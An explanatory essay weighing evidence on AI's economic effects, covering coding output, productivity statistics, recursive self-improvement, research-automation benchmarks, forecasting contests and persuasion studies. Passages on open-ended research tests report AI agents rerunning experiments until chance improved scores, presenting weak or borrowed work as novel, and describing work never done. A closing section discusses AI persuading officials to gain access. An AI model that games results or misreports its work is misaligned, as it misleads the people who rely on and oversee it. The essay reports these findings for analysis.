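In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) traced the work beyond pull requests toward finished products, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: those that complete a line as the developer types, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

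| Stage of work | Output with AI tools, compared with none |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Software releases | 1.3 times |

The figures usually quoted are a 180 percent rise in commits and a 30 percent rise in releases, but they aren't quite comparable. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer and colleagues left agents that work alone out of the release figure because those agents can't release software themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 140 percent, which is still far more than the rise in releases.

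Demirer and colleagues attribute it to the human work that follows the coding, such as reviewing, testing and deciding what to release. The pattern fits an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort at each stage. That is slightly below the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti assume for the economy and well below the 0.6 or so in GATE. With an elasticity that low, an unlimited supply of half the inputs would raise output by only about a quarter. But the estimate covers only a few years in one industry, whose working methods still date from before AI. Firms usually find more ways around a shortage when they have time to reorganise, so the long-run elasticity may well be higher.

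The gains are not visible in how much people use new apps. Demirer and colleagues studied four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps became more common from 2025, sharply so on Apple's store, but total use of newly launched apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps never found even a modest audience. The extra apps may be poor, or people may take a while to discover good ones, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations. The data also leave out software that firms write for their own use, which is probably where a business would first use AI to write code.

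Something similar may be happening in science, where Google DeepMind describes validation, or testing whether an idea is right, as a new bottleneck. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days, an AI agent called Co-Scientist proposed five explanations and ranked the team's own, which was still unpublished, as the most likely. Starting with that explanation could have saved the team years, but they would still have had to run the experiments that showed it was right. More untested ideas wouldn't necessarily be bad, though. If the new ideas are better than the old ones, a laboratory can test the most promising and learn more from the same number of experiments.

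### Output, productivity and jobs

American labour productivity, meaning output per hour worked, has grown faster since ChatGPT appeared than it did before the pandemic, but people disagree about whether AI is the reason. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) estimates AI's contribution. According to a summary by Vistage, a business coaching company, productivity grew by 2.16 percent a year, against 1.43 percent from 2015 to 2019, and AI may have raised the level of productivity by up to 1.3 percent in total. The 1.3 percent comes from putting the time savings that workers report into a model of the whole economy's production, so it depends on the accuracy of those reports. In a separate exercise, Bick and his colleagues correlated the time savings in each industry with its productivity growth relative to its earlier trend, which can't by itself show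 that AI was the cause. In March 2026 Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, changed his mind after a large upward revision to the official data, which he read as showing the first signs of gains from AI.

Economists at the Federal Reserve are more doubtful. Carollo and colleagues think AI's effect on productivity is small so far and that the recent improvement probably reflects causes that predate the spread of generative AI. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) sorted industries into three groups by how much of their work AI could affect. Productivity has grown faster in the most exposed group, which includes finance, information and professional services, but the three groups' trends have been fairly steady over time. These steady trends weaken the case for an AI effect, because productivity may already have been growing faster in industries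 that use many computers and employ many graduates.

Total factor productivity should be the better test because it excludes growth that comes from adding machines. But Soto and colleagues warn that statisticians may attribute AI's gains to investment instead. Statisticians may also miss gains in services, where they often infer output from revenue and so can mistake a fall in price for a fall in production.

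Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist who studies automation, gives the most pessimistic reading of the figures. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he notes that headline labour productivity grew at an annual rate of 1.8 percent in the last quarter of 2025. A Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure that excludes gains from using workers and machines more intensively rose only 0.2 percent over the year. Productivity grew about 3 percent a year during the computer boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s.

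These numbers don't settle much yet. If the time savings that workers report are real and all became output, they would add about a third of a percentage point a year, and productivity figures often swing by more than that from one quarter to the next. So workers could be right about the help they get despite Frey's 0.2 percent, and a year of strong productivity growth could have causes other than AI. However, an effect large enough to produce double-digit growth would be hard to miss, and the data show that it had not arrived by the middle of 2026.

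AI has had similarly little visible effect on the job market. Carollo and colleagues find small and somewhat mixed effects, with some evidence of harm to people early in their careers and in a few narrow occupations. According to Soto and colleagues, firms seem to be hiring fewer young workers instead of laying people off. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment*, based on firms in its part of the Midwest and South, reports that most expect AI to change their staffing little or not at all over the next year and are using it to produce more with their current workers. If many firms succeeded at this, productivity would rise without job losses, so a stable job market is weak evidence that AI is having no effect.

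### Frey's verification tax

Frey's forecast depends less on those figures than on what AI automates. A spreadsheet does arithmetic and a search engine finds documents, and neither makes up its results. Generative AI writes the document itself, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Someone who is answerable for the result therefore has to check it, which takes time and the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. Frey calls this the verification tax:

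net time saved = time saved in producing a draft − time spent making sure it can be trusted

Once AI drafts almost instantly, checking becomes the bottleneck, and skipping it can let errors through. In April 2026, opposing lawyers caught citations that AI had invented in a motion from the prominent New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, and the firm had to answer for them.

Frey thinks this explains why results vary so much. A large study of customer support, where anyone can quickly recognize a good answer, found that AI raised productivity by about 14 percent. Experienced programmers working on their own familiar projects in early 2025 were 19 percent slower with AI, largely because they spent time prompting, waiting and correcting. Frey also fears that firms will stop training junior staff, who would otherwise learn to do the checking.

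The argument is persuasive about where the work goes, and the review queues at He's software company fit it well, but it is less persuasive as a forecast. The programming trial used tools that are now badly out of date, and later studies mostly find gains. More importantly, Frey assumes that checking will stay slow and human. At He's company, automated review overtook human review within months of the order to double output, without obvious failures. But software is unusually easy to check, because a program can be tested by running it. A judge is unlikely to rely on one AI to confirm that another's citations are real. The burden of checking will depend on how much work resembles code and how much resembles a court filing.

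### The productivity J-curve

Weak productivity figures might also mean that the gains are still to come. In 2021 the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described the "productivity J-curve". Adopting a general-purpose technology takes much work that statisticians don't count as output, such as retraining staff, cleaning up data and redesigning procedures. Measured productivity falls while firms do this work and rises steeply once they finish, so its graph is shaped like a J.

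A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year. In the first year, six of them stop their usual work to reorganise the firm around AI. Output falls to 94 while the firm still employs 100 people, so measured productivity drops by 6 percent. The six have produced something valuable, a better-organised firm, but it isn't sold and official statistics don't count it. The next year they return to their usual work, and everyone produces 10 percent more than before. Output rises to 110, and measured productivity rises by 17 percent, well above the true gain of 10 percent. Across a whole economy, official figures understate productivity growth while this unmeasured investment is growing quickly, and overstate it once the investment has levelled off and is raising output.

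The J-curve is a real effect, and Soto and colleagues note that measured gains from earlier general-purpose technologies came years after the investment. But anyone who expects a surge can treat bad productivity numbers as a sign that firms are investing heavily, so the idea needs direct evidence that the hidden investment exists. There is a little such evidence from He's company, where the gains built up over ten months while developers learned the tools and the company rebuilt its review process. Shallow use at most firms, such as staff occasionally asking a chatbot to tidy an email, suggests that few have started anything comparable. Data centres can't be the hidden investment, because their construction is already counted in GDP.

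The data now show impressive gains on particular tasks and almost none in the national totals, which is roughly what we would expect from either slow diffusion or a delayed surge. The totals could be weak because few organisations have changed how they work and the rest will take decades, or because many are partway through changing and will see results at around the same time.

Soto and colleagues suggest watching for a widening gap between the industries most and least exposed to AI, though they caution that the two groups may already have been on different trends. Such a gap would be good evidence that AI is raising productivity. To tell slow diffusion from a delayed surge, researchers would also need to compare firms that reorganised around AI early with competitors in the same industry that didn't, using sales or value added per worker rather than the amount of code produced. If the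 early firms never pull ahead, reviewing, testing or a lack of customers is probably holding back the gains, and neither explanation is right. If they do pull ahead, the test is how long their competitors take to catch up. In a delayed surge, the rest of the industry would follow the leaders within two or three years, whereas under slow diffusion a few firms would stay far ahead and the industry average would barely move.

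## Whether AI can speed up its own development

AI companies have probably reorganised around AI more thoroughly than any other firms. They get each new model before their customers do, and their product is software, which a computer can test. If recursive self-improvement happens, it will probably start at these companies, with each AI doing the research behind a better one.

Much of the case that AI is exempt from ordinary constraints depends on AI speeding up its own development. The predictions that AI will do its own integration, or design robots to relieve a shortage of electricians, depend on abilities that current systems lack. If AI can accelerate AI research, those abilities could arrive in a few years instead of a few decades. Erdil and Besiroglu are unusual in expecting explosive growth without this acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor think their own view holds either way, because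 limits outside the AI system would remain.

### The arithmetic of the loop

Research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Better AI adds research effort, so progress speeds up only if the extra effort outweighs the extra difficulty. A simple way to write this is:

growth rate of A = c × S^r / A

A is software efficiency, or how much AI ability a developer gets from a given amount of computation. S is research effort, and c is a constant. Dividing by A makes progress harder as software improves. The exponent r measures the returns to effort. Over the long run, efficiency doubles r times for each doubling of effort.

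While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies can hire. If AI does it, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research, so S is proportional to A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = c × A^(r − 1)

With r at 1.2, each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 0.87 times as long as the last. With r at 0.8, it takes about 1.15 times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes six months:

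| | r = 0.8 | r = 1 | r = 1.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second doubling | 6.9 months | 6 months | 5.2 months |
| Sixth doubling | 12 months | 6 months | 3 months |
| Time for ten doublings (about 1,000-fold) | 10 years | 5 years | 2.9 years |

In the right-hand column, efficiency becomes infinite after just under four years. That can't happen, so r would have to fall below one at some point, and nobody knows how far software could improve before then. The left-hand column still shows a lot of progress, and it leaves out new chips and new staff, which could keep up the pace even if the loop alone would slow down.

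Published estimates of r don't settle which column is right. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a central value of 1.2. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, find values above or below one, depending on the kind of software.

Estimates of r are so uncertain because r is roughly the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of effort, and records of effort are poor. If efficiency grew by 60 percent a year while effort grew by 50 percent, r would be about 1.16. If effort had instead grown by 80 percent, perhaps because researchers also had better tools, r would be 0.8. An ordinary error in measuring effort can therefore change the forecast from an explosion to a slowdown.

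### Researchers without chips

AI research needs chips as well as ideas, because most ideas for improving a model fail and the usual way to test one is to train a model. A million extra automated researchers would produce plenty of ideas, but they wouldn't add to the supply of chips, and they would compete with experiments for chips because they run on them too. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that some AI researchers already spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents.

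The formula shows how much this matters. Suppose effort depends equally on labour L and experimental chips C:

S = L^(1/2) × C^(1/2)

If L grows in proportion to A and C stays fixed, S grows only with the square root of A. r must then be above 2, instead of above 1, for each doubling to take less time than the last. Acceleration is even harder if labour and chips are poor substitutes. With equal weights and an elasticity of one half, an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double the effort that a fixed stock of chips supports.

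Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how readily labour can replace chips, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their basic model, labour could readily replace chips. It could not in a second model, which allowed for the growing size of the leading AI systems and so of the experiments on them. Both estimates used the same data, so which side the historical record supports depends on what counts as an experiment.

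The usual reply is that a good researcher wastes fewer experiments. Someone who needs half as many runs to reach a result effectively has twice as many chips. In the formula, this skill multiplies C. If the skill improved as fast as software efficiency, S would again be proportional to A, and r would only need to be above 1. The argument about chips therefore depends partly on whether AI can choose experiments well, which people can test.

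### Measuring research taste

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) did so with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing data for training a language model. They separated the choice of experiments from the programming. The AI under test, or a human expert, described an experiment in words. The same coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then wrote the code each time, ran it on one Nvidia H100 chip and reported the result. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time over at most five days.

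Twenty-four experts attempted the tasks, at least two per task, and were paid to study the relevant research before starting. The best human attempt at each task became the baseline. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score and the AI reached it in 20, the AI's "compute multiplier" was 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human's. The multiplier among leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every three months since. Jaffe and Sherburn are more confident in this trend than in any one model's score, because results vary greatly between tasks.

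This is good evidence against the strictest version of the compute objection. Jaffe and Sherburn also found weak evidence that AI can replace some experiments with reasoning. When they made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, keep reasoning while its experiments ran, its multiplier rose by 38 percent and its cost by 53 percent, although the uncertainty interval for the multiplier's increase includes zero.

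Another measure from the same tests, the quality of a model's final result regardless of how much chip time it took, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that trend didn't speed up. When a model beats the expert, the compute multiplier measures how soon the model caught up, not how far ahead it finished. AI has been reaching a good expert's answer much sooner, while the quality of its final answers has improved at a steadier rate.

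The tasks also suit AI better than real research at a leading company would. They fit on one chip, scoring usually takes less than ten minutes, and nobody had to choose which problem was worth solving. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, and the comparison puts the AI at a disadvantage because the experts had been able to see their scores. The strongest humans were also better at telling a real improvement from luck. They measured how much results varied between identical runs, which Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely did.

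None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature, and neither did any of the human submissions. Most of the experts' solutions combined existing methods, as the better AI solutions did. Either the tasks don't require invention or a lot of AI progress doesn't.

When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the probability that better taste alone would sustain an accelerating loop rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that taste improves as quickly on giant training runs as on a single chip.

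### One company's speed-up

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development overall is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic interviewing researchers and studying internal data. They concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't have surprised them. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration.

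Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's combined index of its models' benchmark scores has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

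Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the redactions include the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears most on whether the acceleration can continue. So outsiders can examine the benchmark index but can't verify the 80 percent figure.

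Lifland and colleagues estimate from these findings that AI alone now makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before (80 percent of a 90 percent speed-up). In their own model less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November 2026 was at most 4 percent. They estimate that the speed-up is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, and now see a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

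They reached their new dates in several ways. Extending the recent trend in research taste suggests that AI will surpass the best human researchers in the second half of 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report suggests mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match the 1.7 figure, suggests February 2027, or somewhat later if the speed-up was only 1.2 in May 2026. The methods agree fairly well, but this is limited reassurance because several of them start from METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, and errors in those would make most of the forecasts wrong together.

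If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She is on METR's staff but didn't take part in the assessment. Models improve through better software and more training computation. If only software progress has sped up, it must be perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Finding better software takes both chips and labour, so if the two matter equally, labour must increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. Ideas also run out sooner at the faster pace. She roughly estimates that each researcher must now be doing ten days' work in a day.

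Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic report in May for relying on a staff survey, partly because people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up. Other estimates are far lower. Early in 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times. Kwa (2026) concluded that researchers' output had more than doubled, based on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old.

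Cotra's calculation also depends on how easily labour replaces chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two were one half, no amount of AI labour could more than double the speed of software progress on the same chips. If progress were two to three times as fast, either labour must replace chips more easily than that or Anthropic must have given its researchers many more chips, and the redactions make it impossible to tell which.

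More importantly, we can't infer r from a doubled pace. When AI first adds a lot of research effort, progress speeds up whatever the returns are. The speedup then builds on itself if r is above one and fades if r is below one. A rise from 1.2 in May to 1.7 in November could be the start of an explosion, but it could also come from AI taking over a larger share of the work each month, which would stop adding speed once AI was doing all of it.

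### Well-defined and open-ended research

Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84 on Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, close to the best human experts. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the same model whole research questions, and it failed badly.

The CRUX project took its questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An AI agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for chips, and access to the web. The researchers who had spent months on each question then reviewed the agent's paper as they would any submission. They gave one paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

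The agents completed all of the engineering. They proposed research directions similar to the human researchers', but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, never changed course again, and stopped with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. This suggests that the AI could partly recognise a poor paper but could not turn it into a good one.

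Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work. Kapoor and Narayanan, who both worked on the study, have also publicly taken a position that the result supports. But Kirgis and colleagues saw nearly all the same failures when they repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, and other groups have found similar results.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) tested whether models could match a recent human invention, a way for a model to learn from its own mistakes during training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the paper describing it, each had 3,000 hours of chip time to find an equally good method. Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gains after adjusting for its slower training, apparently by copying older techniques, while Fable 5 achieved none. Both models repeated near-identical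 training runs until chance produced a better score, then wrote up their methods as successes.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) describes a similar test in other sciences. Scientists at US national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up study and the conditions a good paper would have to meet. Nine agents wrote 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records.

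Xuan (2026), in *REE*, offers contrary evidence from 100 problems drawn from active research in five areas of science. Each agent had up to 12 hours to improve a working solution. Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86 percent of the problems and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81 percent, typically within two hours.

The difference is mostly in the feedback. When every attempt gets a score, an agent can make a change, keep it if the score goes up, and repeat this hundreds of times without needing to know why a change worked. An open question has no score, so the researcher has to decide what would count as an answer, notice when an approach is hopeless, and judge whether a result would interest anyone. A score also limits the harm from an agent's false claims, because people can check them easily. Without a score, Frey's verification tax applies to everything the agent writes.

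Some of these tests used models that newer ones have since surpassed. On Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks, Opus 5.5 has nearly three times the multiplier of the model that CRUX used, so it might well write a better paper. Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Their training data probably included the paper on the human method, but they still fell short of the original result. Astra scored highest by rebuilding part of the method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 also tried to build the method, gave up after several failed experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little as its main novelty.

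So these models had trouble both finding good ideas and carrying them out. Owen and Bye add that progress has been exceptionally fast and recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have. The gap exists in late 2026, but it may not last long.

It also doesn't contradict METR's estimate. At Anthropic, people still help choose the problems and judge the results, while AI does much of the work in between. A company can go twice as fast this way even if its AI couldn't run a project alone. But if human judgement takes up a tenth of the work and AI can't speed it up, research labour can never become more than ten times as productive. For the loop to keep accelerating, AI would have to take over that last tenth too, which is the work the open-ended tests cover.

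### A measurement that would settle it

The answer depends on the value of r with the stock of chips held fixed. To estimate it, a developer could record every few months how much computation it needs to train a model to a set level of ability, how many chips went to experiments, and how much of the research AI did. If each halving of the computation took less time than the last, after allowing for extra chips and AI's growing share of the work, r would be above one. The change in pace would be large. After five halvings, each one would take half as long as at the start if r were 1.2, and twice as long if r were 0.8.

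An experiment could give an earlier answer. A company could randomly assign different amounts of AI labour and chip time to similar projects. If ten times the AI labour produced hardly any more progress with the same chip time, the compute objection would be right. Some projects should be open-ended, with outside experts grading the results, because a loop that only improves benchmark scores might not lead to the general abilities that exceptionalists expect.

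Only the leading AI companies have the data to show whether AI can speed up its own development. Sarma and colleagues call the acceleration of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains, and say that competition makes companies reluctant to share what they know about it. The researchers would revise forecasts of slower progress if AI came to automate more than half of AI research.

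Anthropic's own threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause of the speedup. The company told investors in its share-offering documents that it "may imminently meet" that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early-warning threshold by July. But these thresholds measure the current pace of progress, and r depends on how that pace changes next. If Anthropic's pace settles at about twice the old rate while AI does more and more of the research, the loop will have given the company a large one-off boost. If the pace keeps rising through 2027 without a matching rise in chips, the case for r above one will be much stronger.

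## What greater intelligence can and cannot achieve

Even if AI speeds up its own development and becomes far more capable than any person, it may still face problems that more thinking doesn't solve. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades, but it has only just matched the best humans at forecasting world events.

### Why more thinking can stop helping

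Part of the error in many predictions is irreducible, meaning that no reasoning can remove it, because the outcome is partly random or the data don't exist. The Brier score, which many forecasting contests use, shows how this works. It is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. If an event's true chance is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the average score is:

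average Brier score = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster controls only the first term. If the true chance is 70 percent, a perfect forecaster averages a score of 0.21, and someone who says 60 percent averages 0.22, so better judgement can make very little difference. New information can lower the second term, though. If a good poll moves the chance to 90 percent, that term falls to 0.09.

Better data sometimes help surprisingly little. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days. It then grows about a thousandfold in twenty days, so measuring today's weather a thousand times more accurately would extend a useful forecast from ten days to about thirty. Measuring it a million times more accurately would extend the forecast only to about fifty. A more intelligent system might design the instruments, or build flood defences that made the forecast less important, but it couldn't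 stop the errors from growing.

Slow experiments are another limit, which Amodei also accepts. A better scientist might need three rounds of year-long tests instead of ten, but those three rounds would still take three years.

Computation also has limits. Each switch added to a lock doubles the work of trying every combination, so a computer that is a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more switches in the same time. A clever shortcut can sometimes avoid this work, but some problems have no general method of solution. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's proof that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. An AI can't write such an algorithm however intelligent it becomes, although it may still solve any number of particular equations.

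### Intelligence and power

Narayanan and Kapoor base their case more on their distinction between intelligence and power than on these hard limits. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they reject ranking species on a single scale of intelligence. They think tools, rather than biology, set the limits of human ability. Because AI is one of those tools, they see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use it.

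In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that people are slower than computers. In chess, a person working with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they think few practical jobs depend on that kind of speed. In those that do, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers can build a narrow automated tool for the fast parts while people run the overall system.

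The AI Futures Project answers the objection that intelligence is hard to define by citing a joke paper from 2017, which used the same reasoning to argue that no machine could ever be larger than a human. Like intelligence, size has many dimensions, and it's hard to say whether a snake 40 feet long and six inches wide is larger than a person, but a jumbo jet obviously is. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't show that intelligence brings power.

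Comparing AI with people who use AI also creates a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. A person who copies an AI's answers will always do as well as the AI, so no AI could ever count as superior. Their two concrete predictions mostly avoid this problem by allowing the humans only simple automated tools. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think irreducible error is high in both areas and people are already close to the limit of what is achievable.

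Scott Alexander and his colleagues reply that there was no evolutionary pressure to bring human forecasting near the maximum, because nothing on the African savannah rewarded the best possible accuracy. They also deny that there is any single human level, since the best forecaster in a large city will usually beat the best in a village, and new methods keep raising the record. They suggest that someone writing in 1980 would have put the upper limit at the level of professional pundits. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who began studying forecasting systematically around 1985, later identified "superforecasters", a small group with exceptional records. Software that combined many people's forecasts then improved on individuals. Alexander and his colleagues accept that some error is irreducible and that forecasting may have less room for improvement than most fields.

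Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that evolution is irrelevant because they never said biology set the limit. Irreducible error isn't fixed, either. Better polling lowers it, and AI may help people train to use the extra data. They claim that a trained team with fairly simple tools can forecast almost as accurately as possible, whereas in chess vast amounts of computation give a decisive advantage.

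That deals with evolution, but not with the forecasting record. Earlier forecasters also looked hard to beat until someone found a better method. Experiments are needed to find out whether today's best teams are different.

### AI against the best human forecasters

The forecasting site Metaculus has repeatedly compared a team of its best human forecasters, whom it calls Pros, with a team of the best AI bots. Both teams answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcome. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bots' score against the Pros in each season. Zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros won.

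| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

In the summer of 2026, ten Pros faced a team of the ten best bots. The gap between the teams was so small that, if they were equally good, chance alone would produce one at least as large about 94 percent of the time. The margin of error is roughly six points either way, so one team could still be modestly better, but a Pro lead as large as the one in mid-2025 is very unlikely. Four of the ten Pros outscored every individual bot.

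This is a fairly close test of the prediction, because it compares current AI with a team of skilled people. Its main weakness is that the questions are short-term, while many geopolitical decisions depend on what happens years later.

ForecastBench, a separate test, gives a similar result, though its human comparison is weaker. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* reports that earlier in the year the superforecasters had led on those questions by 80.3 to 75.8, on a scale where 100 is perfect foresight.

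Good Judgment, which provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, has a commercial reason to dispute this result, but several of its objections are sound. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human scores come from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. In Good Judgment's own research, teams consistently beat individuals. Many of the questions also have little to do with geopolitics, such as whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo.

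AI systems can also see the market's price for an event and simply repeat it. One older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the 527 forecasters that ForecastBench had tested by August and found that none had beaten the market price after allowing for the number of comparisons. Cassi's system and the superforecaster median came closest. So the market questions don't show independent judgement in either AI systems or superforecasters.

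Other evidence comes from people with money at stake. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, believes a startup founder's claim that his AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months, but founders whose bots lost money have less reason to mention it. Even real profits could come from watching thousands of small markets and reacting quickly, which is useful but isn't the same as better judgement about an election. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, offers stronger evidence because he changed his mind. In 2025 he wrote that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, and he now thinks they are close. When he wrote the 2026 piece, bots held five of the top ten places in a Metaculus tournament. However, he works with an AI forecasting company, so he also has a stake in the question.

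People can use AI too. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of Metaculus's research, cites an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo, now a very old model, made their forecasts 24 to 28 percent more accurate. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point that AI can improve both sides of the comparison. It also means a contest against Pros who can use AI doesn't measure how well people would do without it.

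The forecasting prediction has held so far, since AI has matched the best human team without clearly beating it. But the bots were losing badly a year earlier, and these results give no reason to think they will stop improving at the human level. The next few seasons should be a much better test. If the models keep improving and the score stays near zero, people are probably close to the limit. If the bots lead by ten points or more, as the Pros did in several early seasons, the prediction will have failed.

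AI that forecasts only as well as people could still matter a great deal in practice, because it can be far cheaper. The more successful bots in a Metaculus contest in the autumn of 2025 spent only about $1.40 on each question, so a government could afford forecasts on thousands of questions that it would never put to a team of experts.

### Persuading people against their own interests

Persuasion is one way an AI could turn intelligence into power. An AI that could talk officials into giving it money, access or weaker rules wouldn't need its own robots or army. Narayanan and Kapoor say AI will be much easier to control if fears of superhuman persuasion turn out to be unfounded.

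One criticism of persuasion experiments is that they usually ask people to give up too little. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim after talking to an AI. Others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do willingly. Neither result shows whether an AI could persuade someone to do something dangerous.

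Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues came closer to testing the prediction in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025). More than 1,200 people took part in an online quiz that paid for correct answers. Either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer the quiz takers towards a right or a wrong answer, and the human persuaders could earn a bonus for succeeding. Quiz takers chose the answer the AI argued for about eight percentage points more often than the answer a person argued for. The AI was better than the human persuaders at both helping and misleading people, and those it misled earned less.

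So a long-outdated AI model was better than ordinary, motivated people at talking others into a small loss. That makes it harder to believe that typical human persuaders are near any limit on persuasion. But the prediction is about trained persuaders, and these people weren't trained. The quiz takers also didn't know that they were acting against their own interests. Misleading someone about a trivia question is much easier than talking her into emptying her savings account.

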